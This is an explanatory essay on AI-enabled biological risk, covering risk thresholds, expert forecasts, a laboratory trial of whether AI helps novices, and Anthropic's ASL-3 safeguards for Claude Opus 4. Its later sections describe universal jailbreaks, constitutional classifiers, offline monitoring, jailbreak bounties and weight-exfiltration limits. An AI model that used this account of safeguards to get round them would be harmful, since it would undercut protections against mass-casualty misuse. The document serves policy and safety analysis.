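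Estimates of risk are poor, while testers can measure at least some of what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues therefore want developers to use both risk limits and capability thresholds. A developer would first set a limit on risk, then use a threat model to find the level of capability at which the estimated risk passes that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the developer tests its models against it. The calculation would help the developer choose the threshold, but the estimates are too unreliable to be the only basis for the decision.

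### The formula

For any one kind of attack, the basic calculation is a product of three numbers:

expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths per success

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to misuse of AI in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each kind of attack they consider, they calculate the result with and without AI and take the difference. They then add up the differences.

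An example with invented figures shows how a limit on risk becomes a capability threshold. Suppose ten groups a year try to start an epidemic, each has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding, and a success kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 10 × 0.001 × 100,000, or 1,000 deaths a year, although most years would have none and a rare year would have 100,000. If a regulator will accept at most 500 additional expected deaths a year, and AI changes only the chance of success, that chance can rise from 0.1 to at most 0.15 per cent. The capability threshold is then the ability to make attackers 1.5 times as likely to succeed.

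AI could raise all three numbers. Attempts would rise if a model made more people able to try, or convinced more people that they were able. The chance of success would rise if a model could work out why an experiment had failed. Deaths per success would rise if a model helped someone find a more dangerous agent. Expected deaths are the product of the three numbers, so a model that doubled each would raise expected deaths eightfold, even though a test of any one number would show no more than a doubling.

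Anterola and colleagues add a multiplier for how the developer releases the model. They set it at 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers, lower for one restricted to trusted users, and potentially higher for an open-weight model. Two models with the same abilities could therefore fall on opposite sides of the risk limit.

### What the forecasters estimated

The best-known source of numbers for biology is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which summarises a 2025 study. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 78 per cent had a doctorate and 59 per cent claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

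Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without any added assumption and then assuming AI had reached various levels of ability. The median expert put the baseline at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

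The institute studied safeguards in a separate scenario, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if developers kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and if the law required companies that make DNA to order to screen customers and orders.

These probabilities already combine the first two numbers in the formula, attempts and the chance of success. The remaining number is deaths per epidemic, for which the table uses assumed values. The institute did not publish the table's last three columns, which are calculated from its medians.

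| Scenario | Median yearly chance | Expected deaths if an epidemic kills 100,000 | Expected deaths if it kills 1 million | Expected deaths if it kills 100,000 and the chance is a tenth of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 300 | 3,000 | 30 |
| AI matches the top virology team | 1.5% | 1,500 | 15,000 | 150 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 1,250 | 12,500 | 125 |
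| The same, with safeguards and screening | 0.4% | 400 | 4,000 | 40 |

The column for 100,000 deaths gives a minimum, because the question was about epidemics that kill more than that. Suppose a regulator will tolerate 1,000 additional expected deaths a year. With 100,000 deaths per epidemic, AI that matches the virologists adds 1,200, which slightly exceeds the limit. With a million deaths per epidemic, it adds 12,000, which is well over the limit. If the experts' probabilities are ten times too high, the 1,200 falls to 120, and the developer may go ahead. A tenfold error in one input, which would not be unusual in this field, can therefore reverse the decision.

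To turn such forecasts into a capability threshold, a developer also needs to know how risk changes with a measurable result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey by the institute that comes close to providing this. The institute asked 77 superforecasters and experts to imagine future trials in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with an AI model. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of a large human-caused outbreak was 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of the novices succeeded, 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent did and 1.3 per cent if half did. A regulator unwilling to accept a yearly chance above 0.7 per cent would set the capability threshold at 25 per cent of novices succeeding.

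### A fuller model of lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) calculates the probability from its component factors. The model covers individuals and groups of up to five who cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, so it excludes organisations such as Aum Shinrikyo. Righetti supposes that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack.

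In his central estimate, the number of people able to engineer a virus then grows from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent for the chance of an epidemic and from 2,000 to 8,000 for expected deaths.

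In this model, the number of people able to carry out an attack grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only about sevenfold because the newly able people are less inclined to try. Righetti assumes that, even with AI's encouragement, science graduates attempt an attack at about a fifth of the rate of biologists with doctorates, and everyone else at a lower rate still. Amodei, who worries about the "disturbed loner", thinks that people with advanced training are less likely than others to want to kill. The two views are partly compatible, because people seldom attempt what they don't expect to manage, even if they want to. But if Amodei is right that such loners are likely to try once they are able, Righetti's figure for the effect of AI is too low.

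The estimates have very wide ranges. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the yearly chance is 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without AI and 0.15 to 13 per cent with it. The top of the range without AI is higher than the central estimate with AI.

### Why the estimates are so uncertain

Past attacks are too rare to show which figures are right. Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of recent biological attacks puts an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is loose. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic epidemic were 0.3 per cent, the probability of 50 years without one would be 86 per cent. If the yearly chance were five times as high, at 1.5 per cent, that probability would still be 47 per cent. Both rates are consistent with the record, and waiting to see which is correct could take longer than the lifetimes of those now working on the problem.

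Forecasters disagree widely about the baseline risk. In the survey reported by Parry and colleagues in 2026, the median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter gave 1 per cent or more. Those two annual probabilities correspond to one outbreak in 20,000 years and one in 100 years. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that participants in an earlier forecasting tournament also disagreed, in their case about which period of history to use for a base rate. The later survey counts laboratory accidents as "human-caused", so some of the baseline risk does not come from attacks.

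Another weakness of conditional forecasts is that later estimates may not match them once the condition is met. Most participants in the 2025 study expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute checked with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the earlier answers imply a risk of about 1.5 per cent for 2028 once AI reached that level. Yet the later survey, which the institute began planning in August 2025, again produced a median of 0.3 per cent.

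The two groups of respondents differed, and some of the later group may not have known about o3. The later question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, which if anything should have raised the answers. Most likely, people find a test result more alarming when they imagine it than after it happens and little else has changed. They may be right to discount it, since doing well on a written test is very different from making a virus. If so, the jump to 1.5 per cent is a poor guide for setting a threshold.

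Anterola and colleagues conclude that the public evidence on biology is too limited to support a numerical threshold, so they use the formula to identify which evidence is missing. They do offer a calculation for computer intrusion, where incidents are common and firms count their losses, but they describe its inputs as illustrative.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Even with better estimates, someone would still have to choose the limit. Koessler and colleagues describe three ways regulators have done this: looking at the risks people accept in daily life, copying limits from other industries, and weighing costs against benefits.

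The most common method is to copy existing limits. Limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The median expert predicted a rise of 1.2 percentage points, which is 12,000 times the most lenient of these limits, for an event at least a hundred times as deadly. The comparison is rough because many such limits apply to a single installation. Still, a regulator that adopted similar limits would have to keep a model off the market even if it raised the risk by only a tiny fraction of the predicted amount.

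Weighing harms against benefits accounts for AI's potential benefits, but it requires putting a monetary value on lives. Righetti treats his 12,000 additional expected deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. He takes the $100 billion figure from the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's framework. Someone who valued a life at a tenth of that $8 million would find the same model acceptable under the same $100 billion threshold.

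The limit also needs a baseline. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same percentage increase in deaths from shark attacks. But if the baseline includes competitors' models, each developer can justify recklessness by pointing to the others. Anthropic's argument for dropping its unconditional pledge has the same difficulty.

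For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set the limit. A government also has intelligence about would-be attackers that companies lack, though it knows less than they do about the models.

### Rough numbers or agreed triggers

A developer that refuses to estimate risk still accepts some whenever it releases a model. Writing the limit down beforehand makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the model poses is tolerable. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction of a tenfold increase in damage is much easier to refute than a prediction of a "significant" increase.

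Comparisons between risk estimates are also more reliable than the estimates themselves. In the influenza scenario, safeguards and screening removed about nine-tenths of the increase in risk over the baseline (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). That fraction would be the same if every probability were ten times too high, and it does not depend on how many people an epidemic kills. It still rests on expert judgement, but it supports mandatory DNA screening far more strongly than the table supports any particular limit on deaths.

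The greater danger is that a company under pressure to release a model will pick convenient inputs. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that numerical limits give companies a reason to produce low estimates, and suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. With ranges as wide as Righetti's, a company could choose a favourable figure without saying anything that could be proved false. Rough numbers are therefore more useful for choosing between safeguards than for certifying that a model is safe.

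In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) proposes an approach that doesn't use a probability. He recalls an alert in 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi advised waiting, because his team had agreed beforehand to treat sustained transmission between people as the sign of an emergency, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases.

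In October 2026 he suggested three such triggers for AI, each paired with an action:

- **A person without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement.** Independent evaluators should test models before release.
- **Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory.** Developers of biological design tools should build in watermarks and ways of tracing their output.
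- **There is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires.** Governments should expand screening at DNA suppliers, at laboratories that run experiments remotely and for benchtop machines that make DNA.

Officials can agree on such a list even if one of them puts the yearly risk at 1 per cent and another at 0.005 per cent. The list also focuses on the step from advice to physical work, which sceptics consider the real obstacle. Panjabi thinks AI has already crossed one threshold this year, and that nobody acted because nobody had decided in advance what should happen.

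The weakness in pairing triggers with responses is that, for AI, much of the monitoring needed to detect the triggers is itself listed as a response. In 2023, by contrast, emergency rooms were already collecting the data that Panjabi's team needed. A supplier may be unable to tell that an AI model designed the sequence in an order without watermarks or tracing, and if there is no independent testing, people may learn that novices can solve expert problems only after a novice has done so. Both measures have to be in place before the triggers can work.

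"Substantially" in the third trigger is also as vague as Anthropic's "significantly". Officials could use the later forecasting survey to make it precise. They could agree in advance to act if a quarter of novices succeed in a trial, because the median forecaster's estimate of the risk more than doubles at that result.

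## The laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices

If a capability threshold is set at a quarter of novices succeeding, someone has to run a trial to find out whether a model meets it. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do in biology, ran the first large trial in the summer of 2025. Novices with AI models completed the main sequence of tasks about as rarely as novices with only the internet. Most forecasters had expected a clear benefit, and models had already outscored expert virologists on a written test.

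### From written tests to the laboratory bench

Researchers measure what AI adds in biology in three main ways. In a question test, a model answers written questions by itself. In a planning exercise, people write a plan with or without a model, and specialists grade it. In a bench trial, people attempt the work in a laboratory. Bench trials are the slowest, but they come closest to showing what people could do in practice.

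RAND and OpenAI both published planning studies in early 2024. In RAND's study, small teams playing attackers planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a 2026 paper that compares such studies, lists 15 teams and no significant uplift (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would about 64 per cent of the time have produced a gap between the two groups at least as large as the one observed. The teams with a model used public versions, which sometimes refused to help.

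OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to work out the steps of creating a biological threat. It gave half of them a research version of GPT-4, to reduce refusals. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

These results were reassuring, but the models involved soon became obsolete. In 2025, researchers at SecureBio and elsewhere published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions about laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong, which leaves out explicitly hazardous material. In the multiple-response version, the person or model must mark every correct statement in a list of four to ten and gets no credit for a partly correct answer. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 on the shortest lists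 and one time in 1,024 on the longest.

Expert virologists, who could use the internet but not AI, got about 22 per cent of the questions right. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of the virologists on questions in their own specialties. In the forecasters' scenario, AI matches the top virology team on this test.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those tests included Anthropic's own planning trials for Claude Opus 4.

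A test of a model alone doesn't show what a person can do with it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With access to models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The researchers report that access made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

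On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it, more than the experts scored. But models often did better on their own than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49 per cent and novices using models scored 25 per cent. Only ten people took the written tests, so the exact figures could easily differ with another group. Still, the gap between the models' scores and the novices' is large, even though these tests involved no lab work.

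### How the trial worked

Earlier laboratory studies were very small. The 2026 comparison lists one by Anthropic with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift, and a pilot with ten, whose results tended to favour the AI group but came from too few people to be conclusive.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial, which recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks' practice in the main laboratory techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with the internet and AI models and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't.

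Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and, from August, GPT-5. The models ran without safety classifiers.

The five tasks represent stages of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure very small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus, and measure the amount of a genetic molecule. The core sequence of tasks was growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus. All the materials were low-risk, and the virus cannot multiply on its own.

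Staff told participants what to achieve but not how. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the work began, Hong and colleagues registered their primary endpoint, the main result a trial is designed to measure, as the share of people who completed all three core tasks. This prevented them from picking whichever comparison looked most interesting afterwards. They lowered the standard for producing a virus after the trial ended, because the original one proved unrealistic with the materials supplied, but before they knew who was in which group.

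### The results

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The table shows the success rates for each task, as given in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
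| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring a genetic molecule | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The difference in growing cells came closest (p = 0.059, where the usual limit is 0.05). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent of the AI group succeeded at this task, against 63 per cent of the other group, which was a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner.

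Even the result for the cells calls for some caution, because Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately and did not adjust for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of the tasks, four independent tests would still produce at least one apparently significant result about 19 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁴).

The researchers also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who fails an early step can't reach the later ones, so an early lead carries over. Still, it suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, even if few of them finished.

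### What the estimate of 1.4 rules out

So few people finished the core sequence that the main comparison is not very informative by itself. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which uses the evidence from each task to help estimate the others and accounts for differences in skill between participants. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison.

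The model estimates that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true ratio has a 95 per cent probability of lying in that range, given the data and the model's assumptions. If 10 per cent of novices succeed at a task without AI, the best estimate is that about 14 per cent would succeed with it, with a plausible range of 7 to 26 per cent.

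A tripling is therefore unlikely, at least for average novices using the models of mid-2025, but a doubling, no effect and a modest harm all remain possible. Under the statistical model, the probability that AI helped at all is about 86 per cent. Amodei's estimate of a doubling or tripling falls only partly within the interval, though he was describing different tasks.

A regulator who would accept at most a 1.5-fold rise in attackers' chance of success, as in the earlier invented example, could not tell from this interval whether AI had passed that limit. The ratio also applies to only one task. Making a dangerous virus would require many tasks in succession, including some that the trial left out, so the ratio does not estimate how much AI raises a novice's chance of making one.

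### Why the main comparison had so little power

A trial's power is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish the core sequence. About 75 people in each group would have given them a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large.

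The tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. Only 6.6 per cent of the internet group finished, and the researchers calculate that this left the trial with about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant about 12 per cent of the AI group finishing. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have come out ahead, at 7.8 per cent.

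A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, according to the formula the researchers used in planning. That is more than four times as many people as took part.

### Why models that beat experts may not help novices

The trial could have missed a moderate benefit because of its low statistical power, but that doesn't explain why it didn't find the very large benefit one might expect from models that outscore nearly all virologists on question tests. Hong and colleagues suggest that these tests overstate how much the models help novices, because experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or notice when an answer is wrong.

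The participants' behaviour partly supports this. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model explain the failure. But people who used the models more did not clearly do better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to believe less that the models were helping, while the internet group came to believe more that the models would have helped them.

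Some knowledge, called tacit knowledge, is also hard to convey in words. It includes keeping a steady hand and judging by sight whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, presumably because watching someone do a procedure teaches things that a description leaves out.

AI seemed to help most with growing cells, a task that was expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. It gave no advantage in the final result for assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lies in decisions people make at a computer. Poor manual skill alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern of results.

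Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out why. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, follows the AI group through the DNA task. Sixty people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of these requests as correct. But many people had asked for several pieces of DNA and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their last attempt with both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 succeeded.

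About a fifth of those who made the right choices succeeded, counting from the original 56, which suggests that manual work was the main obstacle. The figure is 41 per cent counting from the 29. The models had also often given wrong advice about a choice that requires no manual skill, so the novices' inability to use correct advice from the models is at best part of the explanation.

The other explanations could also be right. The models did poorly on badly written questions, which is partly a problem with the user. Only about 18 per cent of the internet group completed the same task without a model, so bad advice can't be the whole explanation.

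### Reassuring or inconclusive

People who find the trial reassuring can point out that its conditions were generous. Participants had a laboratory, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They worked on separate, simplified tasks, and the virus was easier to make than influenza. The models had no classifiers. Even so, about 94 per cent of participants failed to complete the core sequence, and AI did not visibly change that.

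The trial also showed that forecasters' expectations had been far too high. Parry and colleagues report that the median forecaster expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent. After learning the results, forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak.

The statistics support calling the trial inconclusive, and some of its conditions were harsher than an attacker would face. Participants had only eight weeks and could not study or consult a model between sessions, whereas a determined person could take months. The trial also measured how novices did on average, while the danger may come from an unusually capable one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 paper, adds that organised groups can gain more from the same advice by pooling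 skills and equipment. It also warns against directly comparing estimates of uplift from written tests, computer work and laboratories, so the contrast between Zhang's large effect and Hong's small one is suggestive rather than exact.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and question whether inexperience is much of a barrier. They think a person can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills, and point out that many students learn them every year.

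The trial gives them some support. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells with no teacher and no AI, which Hong and colleagues had not expected. But most students learn laboratory work from somebody who corrects them, and the trial tried to reproduce the situation of people who have no such teacher. People can also learn individual skills in weeks and still fail at the whole sequence, as most participants did.

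I think the trial is reassuring about large effects from the models that the participants used, and about little else. A result of "no significant difference" does not show that there was no difference, and the best estimate is a gain of about 40 per cent per task. It would also be wrong to cite the high test scores without mentioning that the trial tested what novices do with the models.

### Newer models and the next trial

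As of November 2026, no published laboratory trial appears to have used models released in 2026. Newer evidence comes from written tests and tests of planning. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places a new model among the best on the 107 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test that don't need images. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan the assembly of DNA, and states that it does not directly measure whether they improve results in the laboratory.

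Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes found in the transcripts, and think a new trial could find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable for the DNA task, where correct advice would remove an obstacle that stopped about half of those who tried. Only a trial can show how many of them would then fail at the manual work.

After seeing the first results, forecasters expected little change. Their median prediction was that 7 per cent of an AI group would finish the core sequence in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11 per cent in 2030. They had just been surprised by how badly the novices did and may have overcorrected.

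In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers explains why such studies lag behind the models. Companies usually plan to release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, but setting up the trial took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Money was a smaller obstacle, as the trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one well-known set of biology questions.

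The organiser proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. A repeat of the same size would probably miss a modest uplift, such as a doubling of the success rate. But it would detect the difference roughly nine times out of ten if the rate in the AI group rose to 25 per cent while the internet group stayed near 7 per cent. It is therefore large enough to serve as the trigger that officials might agree on in advance.

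Even regular trials would not show how much AI helps teams of experts design new weapons, which Anthropic's other weapons threshold covers and which is much harder to study safely. Companies would also need safeguards ready before the results came in, because classifiers take months to build. And the organiser's proposal depends on being able to tighten a model's safeguards after release if a trial's results are bad, so it does not suit open-weight models.

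## Claude Opus 4 and the safeguards against biological weapons

Anthropic had to choose safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, about a month before the first large laboratory trial began. Its tests could not show whether the model had reached the threshold for helping novices make weapons or was still safely below it. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards anyway, for the first time, when it released the model. OpenAI took a similar step that July.

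The threshold then covered all CBRN weapons, but nearly all the published evidence was about biology. Anthropic says in the model's system card that it ran no nuclear or radiological tests of its own. The US National Nuclear Security Administration helped test for those risks and shared only high-level results, to protect secrets. For chemical weapons, Anthropic relied on analyses by British and American government institutes.

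### The planning trial and its cut-offs

Anthropic measured uplift most directly in a trial that gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of key steps.

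| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% (± 13) | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% (± 11) | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% (± 13) | 2.53 |

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, alongside Opus 4. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had an uplift of 1.53 on the same marking scheme. All participants, with or without a model, ran into critical failures.

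Anthropic derived two cut-offs from its analysis of the threat. An uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. Anthropic considers a written plan much weaker evidence than real work, but to be cautious it used similar cut-offs for the plans.

Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was slightly below the lower cut-off of 2.8. The internet group averaged 25 per cent, so the Opus 4 group would have needed 70 per cent to reach the cut-off, and it scored 63. That score would have been enough if the internet group had averaged 22.5 per cent. In a group of eight, one person scoring 20 points lower would reduce the average by that much. Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the cut-off to clear the model.

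No model could have reached the upper cut-off, an uplift of 5, because the internet group scored 25 per cent and even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4. Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative, but if that means a gap of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible, since the largest possible gap was 75. On that reading, the trial could clear a model or leave its risk uncertain, but could not show that it was dangerous.

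### Mixed results elsewhere

Most of Anthropic's other tests were "rule-out" tests. A low score on such a test is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but a high score leaves the question open.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks that the model carries out with software tools | Below 50% clears a model; above 80% points to ASL-3 | 83% and 72%, with five attempts allowed |
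| Virology Capabilities Test, questions with images | The expert average of 22.1% | Above it |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80% | Beat experts on 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA that assembles into a pathogen and evades suppliers' screening | Do both for at least one pathogen | Never did both |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
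| Three days of questioning by biosecurity specialists | No fixed line | Substantially more risk at some steps, critical errors at others |

Some of these results barely distinguish Opus 4 from Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already cleared. Sonnet 3.7 also beat the virologists' average, and it answered 18 of the 33 weapons questions better than experts, one more than Opus 4 did, though Anthropic thinks the human grading on that test was unreliable. The models differed more clearly on the virology tasks and in the opinions of outside testers. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), some testers found that Opus 4 "performed qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested".

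Results were much less worrying on tests for the next threshold up, which covers help to state programmes. Opus 4 scored 0.45 on questions about unusual biological engineering, compared with 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7. An expert who spent two days with Opus 4 thought it unlikely to give specialists much help with new weapons.

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 safeguards, although the evidence for it was not entirely clear either. Its scores of 55 and 64 per cent on the virology tasks were in the range that called for further evaluation, and the planning trial had used an early version that was probably weaker than the final one. The written cutoffs therefore did not settle the decision for either model. Anthropic considered all the results together and judged that Sonnet 4 was far enough from the threshold but Opus 4 was not.

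### Why doubt was enough

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force at the time allowed ASL-2 safeguards only for a model "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic had to show that a model met this condition. If it couldn't, the model got the same treatment as one that had crossed a threshold, even without proof that it was dangerous.

An example with invented figures shows why such a rule can make sense. Suppose unnecessary safeguards do 1 unit of harm to a company, and releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does 100 units of harm to society. If there is a one in five chance that the model is dangerous, releasing it without safeguards does 20 units of harm on average, while safeguards that work do 1. The company should then leave them off only if the chance of danger is below 1 per cent, and tests on groups of eight to ten people can't provide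 that much certainty.

Anthropic also had a practical reason to act early. It had seen some improvement on weapons-related tests in Sonnet 3.7, and after releasing that model it decided to protect its next leading model even if it had not yet established that the protection was necessary. It wanted the safeguards working before it needed them, and it expected to learn from running them. So the mixed results of May 2025 confirmed a decision it had largely made already. If it had waited for those results before starting to build classifiers, it would have had to delay the model or release it unprotected.

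At launch, Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the ASL-3 protections if the model didn't need them. The Active Site trial, in which Opus 4 was one of the available models, later provided some evidence on that question. The trial's estimate of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task and its plausible maximum of 2.62 are both under the 2.8 cut-off. But the cut-off applied to a whole weapons plan, so the comparison doesn't settle whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards.

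The rule becomes less useful over time, because once every new model falls into what Anthropic later called the "zone of ambiguity", the rule no longer separates the dangerous models from the others. A developer that already has safeguards also has less reason to pay for the slow trials that could show whether a model is dangerous.

### What Anthropic switched on

GovAI's August 2026 survey, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, sorts developers' defences into five practices. Developers can filter the data they train a model on, or train the model afterwards to behave safely. Once the model is in use, they can monitor it and control who has access. Tests before release help them decide which of these measures a model needs. In 2025 Anthropic mainly added monitoring and access controls to a model it had already trained to refuse dangerous requests.

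Trained refusals alone were not enough, because people could easily find jailbreaks online that worked on most AI models. Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which get useful answers to most questions in a field. Its experts thought that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. A jailbreak that extracts one fact would be little help to them, so the safeguards do not aim to hide single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin.

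The main new defence was a set of what Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers. The "constitution" describes in writing which requests are forbidden, which are acceptable but close to the threat, and which are clearly harmless. In the pastry example, a question about a failed folding might be forbidden, one about how butter melts acceptable, and one about sandwiches clearly harmless. Anthropic had a language model write many examples of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers run during conversations, and at first they covered only biological weapons.

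Slower, more accurate classifiers check conversations afterwards. They can't stop an answer, but they can show that a jailbreak is in use. Anthropic also pays outside firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. Its bug bounty pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. A skilled person who needs 50 hours to find one worth $26,000 would earn $520 an hour, which Anthropic hopes is enough to persuade people to report jailbreaks rather than sell them.

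Some legitimate scientists need answers that the classifiers would block. Anthropic exempts organisations from certain blocks after checking that they are genuine, have basic security and have followed its rules. It continues to monitor how they use the model.

These safeguards don't help if somebody steals the model's weights. Anthropic listed more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, mainly from sophisticated non-state attackers. An employee who wants access must use a physical security key, state a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically.

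The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are so large, this limit makes stealing them slow. If a hypothetical model's weights filled two terabytes and an intruder could move only 20 gigabytes a day without raising an alarm, the theft would take 100 days. Anthropic called its first version of this control preliminary.

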